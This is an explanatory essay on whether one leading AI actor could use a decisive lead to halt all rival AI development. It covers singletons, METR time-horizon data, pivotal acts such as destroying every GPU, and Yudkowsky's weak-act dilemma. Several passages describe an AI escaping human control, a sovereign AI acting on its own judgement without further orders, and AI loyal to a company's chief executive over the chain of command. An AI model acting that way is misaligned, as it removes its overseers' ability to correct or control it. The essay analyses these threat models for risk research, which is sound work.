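# Whether a benevolent leader in AI could stabilize the world early and avert AI catastrophe

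## What is the argument that one AI leader could prevent catastrophe?

In debates about AI risk, *stabilization* means using a lead in AI to prevent all later dangerous AI development, by anyone. The *leading actor* is whoever is furthest ahead in AI capability, which could be a company, a state, a coalition, a person or conceivably an AI system. Some people who worry about AI catastrophe hope that a well-meaning leading actor might gain power over its rivals early and use it to end the danger for good. Others find this prospect frightening, because an actor strong enough to stop everyone else's AI projects could also use its power for many other things.

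Most of the debate concerns *superintelligence*, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Much of it starts from the worry that developers will build superintelligence before they know how to make it *aligned*, meaning that it reliably does what its developers or controllers intend.

### Many routes, one block

People who expect an AI catastrophe often argue by listing ways it could happen. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, names four *catastrophe routes*. AI might escape human control and disempower humanity. Malicious or careless people might misuse it, for instance to make biological weapons. Great powers might go to war over it. Or the world might settle into a harmful condition it cannot get out of, such as a stable global dictatorship. A book chapter by Sotala has the same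 structure, listing many ways for things to go wrong, any one of which would be enough for disaster. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) imagines a future in which the AI transition has gone very badly and looks for the different scenarios that could have led there.

Even if each route to catastrophe is unlikely, the combined risk can be high. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four independent routes has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance of escaping all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, which leaves a 59% chance of catastrophe.

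The case that AI catastrophe is likely is weakest where it treats the dangers as independent. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2022), put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90% because many separate things have to go right. But he conceded that these things are correlated, since a world able to solve one of the problems is more likely to be able to solve the rest. Lengthening the list therefore cannot push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. A single condition that would block every route to catastrophe is a *common-mode defeater*, by analogy with the engineering term "common-mode failure", in which one fault disables several safeguards. Soares's own candidate is a rapid rise in humanity's competence about AI, which he does not expect. An early, benevolent leader is another candidate.

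Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, gave the standard argument for why building one safe AI is not enough. If every AI project carries some risk of catastrophe, humanity's chance of survival falls exponentially with the number of projects until something ends the period of risk. At 5% per project, again an invented figure, the chance of surviving twenty projects is about 36%, and the chance of surviving sixty is under 5%. A careful team that aligns its own system removes only the risk from its own project. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, call this a local solution. A global solution has to cover every AI that anyone might build, and one family of global solutions uses the first superintelligent AI to prevent the others.

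If a leading actor with aligned AI could find and halt every other dangerous project, it would block the first three of the four routes to catastrophe. Nobody else would build a system that escapes control, terrorists would not obtain the models they need, and great powers would have no AI race to fight over. The leader could also block the fourth route by stopping a rival from imposing permanent tyranny, but only by holding the kind of power that such tyranny requires.

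Barnett and Scher are far from persuaded that anyone should try. They rate a "US National Project", in which the US government races for advanced AI and then takes unilateral control of its development worldwide, as low in risk from misuse but high in risk from loss of control, war and bad lock-in. These ratings are their own judgements. They cover the race as well as its aftermath, so they are compatible with the claim that a leader who had already won could block the first three routes.

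The block might also not cover every risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a slower process in which local disruptions from AI wear down democratic institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock causes a collapse. Halting the next generation of AI would not address the systems already in use, so a leader would have to govern the use of AI as well as its development. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) disputes the related "all or nothing" view that alignment is the one problem that matters because aligned AI will solve the others. It argues that some challenges will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and that some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only in advance. If that is right, even a benevolent and powerful leader could arrive too late to address some of these challenges.

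### Where the idea comes from

The central concept is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *singleton*. In a mailing list reply, Bostrom (1998) was still looking for a good definition, but he was already clear that a singleton could contain many independent minds. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a short note that a philosophy journal printed in 2006, defines it as a world order with one decision-making body at the top. That body can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

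Bostrom's concept of a singleton is much broader than world government. His examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine. Another is a moral code that spreads everywhere because people benefit from following it and enforcing it on others. All of these can solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom lists dangerous arms races first among those problems.

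The argument about AI leaders comes from a brief passage near the end of the note. Bostrom writes that an agency with a decisive lead from a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use its technological superiority to keep others from catching up. He cites Eric Drexler's 1980s book on nanotechnology, *Engines of Creation*, so the idea is older than the word "singleton". Bostrom does not present it as a rescue plan, and he warns that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket." A state that adopts ruinous policies may lose out to its competitors, and its people may emigrate or copy a more successful neighbour, but a bad singleton has no rivals to compete with it and no neighbours for its people to join or copy.

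In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let its holder overcome all rivals and keep its position a *decisive strategic advantage*. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2018), Takahashi proposes a stricter test, under which the holder must have an effective countermeasure to every move an opponent could make.

The book's main example of a leader deciding how to use such an advantage is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. *Superintelligent takeover*, Dialogue Review's magazine adaptation of the chapter, retells it. The United States may have been able to dominate the world. John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, advocated a preventive nuclear strike on the Soviet Union, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported preventive war. The government instead proposed the Baruch plan in 1946. It would have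 handed nuclear technology to an international agency under the United Nations, and no permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed penalties for cheating. Stalin refused, and by 1949 the Soviet Union had its own bomb. We cannot tell from one case how often a leader would fail in this way, but this one shows that even a large lead and a fairly generous plan may not stabilize the world.

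### The chain of conditions

For one leader to avert AI catastrophe, six things have to be true:

1. One actor gains a decisive strategic advantage before catastrophe strikes.
2. That actor's AI is aligned.
3. The actor is benevolent.
4. The actor chooses to stabilize the world, and succeeds.
5. The result lasts as long as the danger does.
6. The result is not itself a catastrophe.

If all six hold, AI catastrophe does not happen. This is nearly true by definition, and critics can accept it while questioning how likely it is that all six hold. That likelihood depends a good deal on how correlated they are.

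This argument closely resembles the pessimist's. Soares's list of things that must go right includes a leading organization. That organization has to know of a workable strategy and have enough time to align its AI, probably because nobody else can build such a system for several years. Its managers have to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and its team must not split up or leak. Barnett and Scher's requirements for a US National Project are similar. The project must keep its lead, avoid war, avoid building misaligned AI, turn better AI into a decisive advantage, and avoid an authoritarian power grab at home. The leader would therefore block many routes to catastrophe at once only if many things first went right for the leader.

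Failure is also worse at some points than at others. If no actor gains a decisive lead, the world faces the same dangers as before. If an actor gains the lead but its AI is misaligned, the result is the loss-of-control catastrophe. If the AI is aligned but the actor is malicious, the result may be a tyranny that nobody can remove. An attempt to stabilize the world that fails partway can therefore leave it worse off than no attempt.

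Conditions 5 and 6 are hard to meet together. The danger from AI has no obvious end date, so stabilization may have to last a very long time. But nobody can correct an arrangement that is impossible to overturn. This is usually called *lock-in*, which means that a regime or set of values becomes so firmly fixed that it lasts indefinitely. Locking in the wrong values could be an *existential catastrophe* even if everyone survived, because the term covers any permanent loss of most of the value humanity's future could have had.

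### Benevolence and competence

Here, an actor is *benevolent* if its aims give real weight to everyone's interests, and *competent* if it chooses well and carries out its choices. An actor can easily have one quality without the other, though people who hope for a good leader tend to imagine both together.

Soares's example of a failing world is the American response to COVID-19. In his hostile summary, the federal government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and warned citizens not to use such equipment. Even if every official involved had sincerely wanted to protect the public, these measures would have been no more effective, because the officials would still have lacked competence.

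Stalin's response to the Baruch plan is an example of the reverse. He saw that the Soviet Union and its allies would be outvoted in the new arrangement, so he turned it down, and the Soviet Union had a bomb three years later. This was a skilful way to pursue his own ends, but few people would say that those ends gave real weight to everyone's interests.

The literature focuses more on a leader's competence than on its benevolence. Bostrom describes a "wise singleton" in *Superintelligence*, but the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* explains that "wise" there means patient and savvy about existential risks. That is a kind of competence, and it leaves open whose interests count. Soares also focuses on competence. He leaves misuse out of his model because he feels fairly optimistic that the people in charge will be reasonable if humanity clears all the other hurdles. *Preparing for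 the Intelligence Explosion* sets a broader standard, that those with most power over superintelligence be "responsible, competent, and accountable". Accountability is useful because outsiders may have no way to check an actor's motives before it is too late to object.

A selfish actor could stop its rivals just as well as a benevolent one. Hoffman, in *Paths to singleton*, argues that any established singleton would have the incentive and ability to suppress other agents of similar power. His model assumes agents that always try to gain resources and remove threats, which one can't assume of a human government. Still, the point seems right for most actors, and a tyrant has more reason than anyone to forbid rival AI projects. Benevolence matters mostly at condition 6 in the chain, which concerns how the actor treats everyone else once it has no rivals left.

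### Who the actor might be

One candidate is a company, or a small group inside one. Soares's list is based on this idea, and its supporters often have in mind a *pivotal act*. This is a single deliberate action, made possible by powerful AI, that greatly and lastingly improves humanity's prospects, usually by stopping others from building dangerous AI. The idea is appealing because a few careful people might be enough, but companies are subject to governments. Bostrom expected states to nationalize any project on their territory that seemed close to a breakthrough, and Dewey held that a strategy for ending the risk must be able to withstand government involvement.

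A state or a coalition of states already has armies and legal authority, and is harder to push aside. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* series, predicts that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage and treats the race as one that the free world has to win. The *entente strategy* is the proposal that a coalition of democracies gain a clear AI lead and use it to shape a stable world order. Barnett and Scher draw their US National Project from Aschenbrenner and from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. However, a state cannot easily pursue such a lead without alarming other states, some of which have nuclear weapons.

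The remaining candidate is an AI system. Dewey's options for ending the risk period include both an AI-empowered project, in which people use AI as a tool, and a *sovereign AI*, which acts continuously on its own judgement rather than on separate orders. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, has proposed a more modest "AI Nanny", a powerful but limited system that would keep the planet under control while people work out how to bring about a good Singularity, his term for the upheaval that far more capable AI would cause. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, the Nanny has mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers, and it might hold back further development temporarily or permanently. Bostrom's note suggests that a superintelligent singleton could be gentler. It might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise be almost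 undetectable in daily life.

With a sovereign AI, the second and third conditions merge. Aligned AI does what its developers or controllers intend, and when the leader is a company or a state, whether those people intend well is a separate question. A sovereign AI takes no further orders, so it must have good values itself, and its developers must get them right before it takes charge.

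## Could one actor gain a decisive lead?

A decisive strategic advantage is the first condition in the chain, and no company or country has one today. Most people who expect someone to gain one think a small lead would grow into it.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Under the "dominance doctrine", the first actor to build superintelligence gains overwhelming military and economic power over everyone else. Under the "extinction doctrine", humanity loses control of superintelligence and probably dies out or permanently loses its power. Under the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over much human work but never allows one actor to prevail over all the others. Many experts hedge between the three.

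The first two groups largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop, but disagree about whether its makers can control it. Someone in the extinction camp can therefore accept that a small lead would become overwhelming and still deny that any human would hold it.

### From a small lead to an overwhelming one

The argument for dominance has four steps:

1. **Research.** AI systems take over most of the work of improving AI. The speed of progress then depends on how good those systems are. The leader has the best ones, so it pulls further ahead.
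2. **Technology.** The leader puts its AI systems to work on other fields, such as chip design, robotics and weapons.
3. **Industry.** Automated factories turn the new designs into machines in large numbers. Some of those machines are better chips, which speed up the research again.
4. **Arms.** The leader becomes able to neutralize its rivals' defences cheaply and at little risk to itself. The means that Amadori and colleagues list include swarms of autonomous drones, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence.

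Aschenbrenner thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because AI might go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman in a few months.

The leader in this argument is usually a state, but Cotra (2026) applies it to a company in *Could a company overpower nations?*. She notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. If AI enormously accelerates AI research, the same gap in time becomes a much larger gap in capability. Cotra sees a good chance that a company with a few months' lead at that point would quickly build AI vastly more powerful than anything its competitors have.

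She describes two ways the company could then threaten the state. It could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop advanced weapons, which is a short version of the four-step argument. Or it could sell the AI to the government. The police and the army would come to depend on it, because nothing weaker could protect them from other AI, and the AI might be loyal to the company or its chief executive instead of the normal chain of command. The company would not need its own factories or weapons for this second route, so objections about how long it takes to build things do not apply.

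### What a few months are worth

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models have reached 27 hours.

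If two developers follow the same curve L months apart, and the time horizon doubles every D months, the leader's time horizon is 2^(L/D) times the follower's.

| Lead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | about 100 times |

Exponential progress does not by itself widen a leader's proportional advantage, although Amadori and colleagues say that any gap could only grow once AI automates the research and progress becomes "exponentially compounding". If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the leader's will remain 3.2 times as long as that of a follower six months behind. For the ratio to keep widening, either the doubling time has to keep shrinking or the follower has to fall more than six months behind. If the leader's doubling time halves, its advantage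 over that follower grows from 3.2 times to 10 times in six months. It then stays at 10 times if the follower speeds up in the same way when it reaches the same stage.

These ratios don't measure relative power. A company whose model has a 27-hour time horizon is not 3.2 times as powerful as a rival whose model has an 8.5-hour horizon.

METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are much "cleaner" than most paid work. Even an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. Models did worse on the tasks requiring judgement that METR added in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of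 them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

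Power also depends on other things, such as how many copies of a model its owner can run, what machines those copies control, and who will follow the owner's orders. A tenfold lead might make no military difference, while a much smaller one might matter a great deal if it took the leader past some threshold, such as being able to break into any rival's network.

### Is the leader pulling away?

The argument depends heavily on its first step, and there is now some evidence on it. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up was 1.9 times on Anthropic's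 version of a combined benchmark index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

This supports the claim that AI can speed up AI research. It does not show that Anthropic is pulling ahead of its rivals, because they use AI in their research too. If every leading company speeds up equally, a three-month lead stays three months long but represents more progress than it did before.

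Public models alone show less of a change. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on a forum for AI researchers and enthusiasts, put growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also tenfold a year, so on this rough comparison growth was fast but steady through 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration is clear only when one includes the companies' unreleased models. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) If so, outsiders would find it hard to notice a leader pulling away.

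**Diminishing returns and bottlenecks.** Sceptics expect bottlenecks or diminishing returns to slow the feedback. In *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation on the arguments of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Wu (2022) points out that a leader may hit a bottleneck and slow down while its rivals catch up. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that if half of all research work is something other than coding, and none of it can be skipped, even instant coding can at most double output. His colleagues disagree about the assumptions, and AI is also getting better at the non-coding work. The forum post predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, which had not shown up in METR's figures by November. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of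 bottlenecks, so readers cannot check it.

Computing power is the bottleneck people mention most, but it limits the followers more than the leader. If AI systems do the research, an actor with seven times as many chips can run roughly seven times as many AI researchers. A compute shortage could therefore slow everyone down and still preserve the leader's advantage.

**Diffusion and theft.** A leading AI project could lose its advantage through leaks, departing employees, or spying. In *Superintelligence*, as Wu summarizes it, Bostrom gives two reasons why an AI project might suffer less from this than earlier projects did. AI systems that share one goal have no motive to betray each other, and a rival that learns of a better method still needs time to switch to it. Wu answers that rivals work from the same published science and can make the same breakthrough independently, without stealing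 anything. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's report were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This implies that the company has knowledge its rivals lack, and that a few pages of text could give them some of it.

### The gaps in late 2026

The gap between the leading American companies looks small. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company, working independently and testing models it had not released, had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Neither company thinks these flaws put the public in immediate danger.

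This is what we would expect from Wu's point about independent discovery, and it suggests that the two companies are close together at the front. We can't tell how close, because they are withholding their methods and the exact dates. One company may have been several months ahead of the other, and they may not have found the same weaknesses.

Anthropic once expected a wider gap. In a fundraising document reported by TechCrunch and quoted by Amadori and colleagues, it predicted that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards. This may still come true of a small group of companies, but that would not by itself give any one of them a decisive lead.

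The gap between countries is wider. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimates that American companies are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and have roughly seven times as much computing power. At the current doubling time, that lead corresponds to a factor of about 3 to 6 in time horizon.

Two reports from the research group Epoch AI suggest that the hardware gap will last for some years. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, counted cooling units in satellite images of one of China's largest AI data centres to estimate its power supply, and from that its number of chips. Their estimate, which has a wide margin of error, is the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site. They expect the Chinese site to remain far behind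 until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's chips will supply roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia's, and think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

The United States has seven times China's computing power but has so far gained a lead of less than a year, which suggests that ideas spread quickly or that extra chips bring diminishing returns. But human researchers have done most of the work so far, and China has many of them. Once AI does most of it, the hardware gap could matter more.

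### From better AI to power over others

The later steps of the argument have much less evidence behind them, and both sides rely on historical comparisons. Wu grants that European ships and guns overwhelmed peoples who had nothing like them. But the American nuclear monopoly never became control of the world, and even the bomb came seven years after scientists discovered nuclear fission.

The difference between the cases is the size of the technological gap. Europeans had weapons centuries ahead of their opponents', while the Soviet Union needed four years to match the American bomb. AI leaders are months ahead of their rivals. Their lead could be decisive only if a few months of AI-driven progress could equal decades or centuries of ordinary progress. Believers in the replacement doctrine think it could not, and nobody has yet seen AI do this across a whole economy.

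Even with an excellent design for a drone or a missile interceptor, somebody has to mine the materials, build the factory and test the product, and much of this is hard to speed up. Robots could shorten the work, but somebody has to build the first robots. By contrast, a model that can break codes or hack networks gives its owner a weapon at once, and the December announcement makes this part of the argument much less speculative. Cyberattack is probably the quickest way to turn a lead in AI into a lead in power.

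Aschenbrenner claims that the leader's military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", because it would have better sensors and targeting, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. But a deterrent works even if only a few warheads are likely to get through. If a country launches 300 warheads and the leader stops 99% of them, three still land, and most governments would not risk losing three cities. The leader would also have to be confident in a defence it had never tried against a real attack. The interceptors would come late, because they depend on the robot factories. A cyberattack on the enemy's launch systems could come sooner, but it would have to disable nearly all of them at the same moment. Deterrence therefore looks like the strongest obstacle to a quick and complete victory over a nuclear power. It gives less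 protection to countries without nuclear weapons, and none to a government threatened by a company on its own soil.

Like Bostrom, one reader of Cotra's essay expects governments to step in, and thinks partial or full nationalization is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The companies' handling of the cryptographic weaknesses fits that view, since they promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

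The balance of power between governments and AI companies is less one-sided than this suggests. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal describes how Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it, while the military was relying on its model Claude to support operations in Iran. Segal adds that the leading companies understand their technology better than regulators do, so a breakthrough might take governments by surprise.

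A government can seize a leading AI company only if it notices the danger while its police and army are still stronger than the company. At present, any government paying attention could do it. But a seizure would transfer the company's lead to whoever runs the government, who already commands an army.

### The window for action

A leader who wants to stabilize the world has a limited time to do so, starting when the leader first becomes able to stop all other dangerous projects and ending when some rival becomes able to resist. A rival may be able to resist well before it catches up because, as Wu points out, it usually takes less time to acquire the power to block someone than the power to dominate them.

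Suppose a leader is six months ahead and spends two months checking that its new AI is aligned, then three more preparing to act. That leaves one month, or none if the nearest rival can defend itself after closing only five-sixths of the gap. These numbers are invented, but the top American companies lead each other by a few months at most, which leaves little room for mistakes.

Faster AI progress does not lengthen this window. The leader can do more each month, but a six-month lead still leaves only six months for work that moves at human speed, such as persuading a cabinet, training staff or pouring concrete. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to replace the cryptography in their own systems and still expect to need until the first half of 2027. A leader could gain time by slowing its rivals down, but rivals who saw this coming might attack or sabotage the leader first.

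The leader may also not know when its lead is decisive. To find out, it would have to compare its best model with unreleased models that rivals are trying to hide. It may act too early and fail, or wait too long for certainty.

Safety work uses up the same months of lead time. Cotra concedes that keeping several companies level so that none can dominate would tighten the race and leave less slack for making AI safe. One of the rules she favours instead would require companies to sell any model they use internally. That would make it much harder for a company to build a secret and overwhelming advantage. It would also nearly eliminate a benevolent company's chance to stop its rivals, because it would have to offer them the tools it had hoped to use against them.

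## What is the least such an actor would have to do?

A leader who had only a few months would want the smallest action that is still enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "pivotal act", made the best-known attempt to work out what that action might be. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone.

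Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI alignment material in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia. Its entry *Pivotal act* reserves the term for actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a fatal one. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal, because the game would go on much as before.

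Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis both fail this test. People used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and the race to build more powerful AI continued. The entry lists even a unified world government with strong monitoring of dangerous technologies as only a borderline case. It gives no reason, but such a government would still not know how to align a superintelligence, and it might not last.

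The definition is deliberately strict because Yudkowsky worried that people would do easier, more respectable work, such as papers on self-driving cars and unemployment, and then argue that it was somehow relevant to survival.

Usage has shifted all the same. "Pivotal" at first covered disasters too, so an AI that killed everyone would have been a pivotal event. By late 2021 researchers were using the word only for good events, because they kept needing a term for winning moves. Many people now use "pivotal act" more narrowly, to mean shutting down every rival AI project. Others use it more loosely. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a forum writer complained that people were applying it to anything that delays AGI "for a few years or decades". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what a human mind can.)

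### Why a limited task

A minimal act is worth looking for because less has to go right in alignment. A sovereign AI needs a good grasp of everything people value, while an AI that carries out one bounded job and then stops might need to grasp much less.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes the advantages of a limited AI over a sovereign one. A limited AI can check with its users before and during the job. Its makers can limit its abilities to what the job requires, whereas a sovereign AI would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Explaining to a machine what counts as doing one job safely is also probably easier than explaining all of human values. But the entry estimates that moving from a sovereign AI to a limited one might only reduce the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

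Yudkowsky's test case, the strawberry task, is to get an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the level of their cells, and then do nothing else. Copying cells is far beyond present technology, so only a very capable AI could do it. If the AI copies the strawberry instead of pursuing some project of its own, its developers can direct it, and if it then stops, they can also limit it. A developer who could build an AI this capable, direct it and limit it could perhaps get it to perform a pivotal act and then stop.

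But the strawberry task may be harder than the real problem. An AI that cared about people would have reason to object to doing nothing while some of them died and rival projects grew more dangerous. So an AI could fail the task and still be safe to use.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted that the limited version is much easier. In an exchange beneath the Arbital entry, he argued that an AI that has to wait for human instructions at every important decision would fall far behind one that could predict what the humans would say. He also thought that ordinary mistakes in these predictions would be harmless, since no sensible predictor would expect its users to ask for their own deaths. Yudkowsky replied that this assumed that the hardest part of alignment, getting a powerful AI to aim at what its users want, was already solved. He thought it more than 50% likely that a sovereign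 AI is a lot harder to build. But he allowed that nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything you specify, in which case aiming for a limited task would make the problem only slightly easier.

A limited AI also has a drawback for anyone relying on a benevolent leader, because its owners can give it another order the next day. They may hold enormous power even if the first act they order is small, and they face the temptation to misuse that power for as long as they keep the AI, whereas the builders of a sovereign AI are tempted most while they are building it.

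### The weak-act dilemma

Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act is destroying every GPU in the world, the chips that developers use to train most AI models. He does not recommend this. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he says it would take slightly more power than an adequate act needs. He adds that an AI capable of it would be needlessly hard to align, because the machines doing the work would have to operate safely all over the Earth. He says he has an easier act in mind but will not name it, because every act he knows of is far outside what people can respectably propose in politics.

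The example matters because of what it implies about the AI required. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Once one actor can build AI that could destroy the world, others will soon be able to. Yudkowsky's figure is five more actors within two years.
2. A safe but weak AI does not stop them. Neither does a sponge, which is also very safe.
3. If people could stop them without advanced AI, they could do it today. They can't, because the other actors are about as capable as they are and do not want to be stopped.
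4. So the act needs an AI that can do things its makers could not have worked out for themselves.
5. An AI with that much ability is dangerous unless its makers have aligned it. Weakness no longer keeps anyone safe.
6. The makers cannot practise the act itself. They must train the AI in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over the first time it matters.

He concludes that there are no "pivotal weak acts", because anything strong enough to save the world is too strong to be safe by default, and so requires the alignment that the leader was hoping to do without. He sets a low standard for that alignment, and would accept an AI that performed the act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

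The third premise is the most doubtful. People may fail to stop dangerous AI because they do not know how or because they have not agreed to do it, and only the first problem requires superhuman intelligence. If the American and Chinese governments both wanted to close their largest AI data centres, they could do so without help from AI. A fairly weak AI might help them reach an agreement, for instance by making the danger clear or cheating easier to detect. Yudkowsky's example of a weak act is to have GPT-4 post well-argued science on Twitter, and he is surely right that this would not stop a rival lab. But it is not a strong example, and its failure does not show that every weak act would fail.

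The fifth premise rests on the claim that an AI's abilities spread from one task to others that use the same skills. Yudkowsky compares this to driving, where nobody can build a system that drives red cars well but cannot drive blue ones. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questioned this in 2021 because he thought an AI might become far better than people at proving theorems without acquiring any goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky did not rule this out, and said that if proving theorems were enough for a pivotal act, he would want to pursue that at once.

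Since then AI has become extremely good at mathematics and nobody has lost control of the world, which somewhat supports Ngo. But the skill has had effects outside mathematics, as the weaknesses that turned up in internet cryptography show, and nobody has found a theorem whose proof would stop a rival AI project.

Ngo was thinking of a different act, using AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. Many researchers now hope for something like this. Yudkowsky thought it would be more dangerous than the physical engineering needed to destroy chips, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He wanted an AI that thinks about as few dangerous subjects as possible. Ngo replied that solving an intellectual problem seemed safer than acting in the world, and Yudkowsky answered that every output of a powerful AI is an action in the world.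 The least a leader would have to do depends on which of them is right. If Ngo is, the leader could start with research that threatens nobody.

### How much time an act buys

If a leader destroyed every AI chip, other people could build more. A later forum post, *We should think about the pivotal act again*, objects that Yudkowsky's example focuses too much on hardware and too little on people and power structures.

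Better algorithms would also let people do more with the chips that survived. In a simple model, the act cuts the world's AI computing power by a factor of k. Each year afterwards, better algorithms multiply what a given chip can achieve by a, and new production multiplies the stock of chips by b. After log k / log(ab) years, the world's chips can achieve as much as they could before the act.

| Computing power left | Gain from algorithms per year | Growth in chips per year | Years until recovery |
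|---|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 3 times | none | 6.3 |
| One thousandth | 3 times | 2 times | 3.9 |
| One thousandth | 10 times | 2 times | 2.3 |

The model's inputs are invented, and rebuilding factories might take longer than it allows. But even destroying 99.9% of the world's AI hardware might gain only a few years, and would gain fewer if AI were speeding up research on algorithms. *AGI Ruin* argues more generally that holding back only delays the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely worldwide.

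Whether a few years would be enough depends on how people use them. If catastrophe would otherwise come in six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give people five to twenty times as long to work on alignment. The delay would help much less if the problem needs fifty years of work.

Defenders of the idea answer that an adequate act has to include preventing anyone from replacing the chips, not just destroying the hardware and then switching the AI off. But the act then becomes a permanent system of enforcement, which is a much larger undertaking than a single limited task.

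Governments would also respond. Destroying hardware in other countries is at least sabotage, and some of the hardware would belong to those countries' armed forces. The team's own government might arrest its members and take over their AI. To avoid this, the team would need either the backing of a powerful state or an AI able to hold off every army on Earth. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he could not see how anyone would realistically get into this position, even if alignment were solved. He found it easier to imagine the head of a leading lab making an emergency pact with a small state such as Singapore, but larger states would be strongly tempted to seize the AI from a small one.

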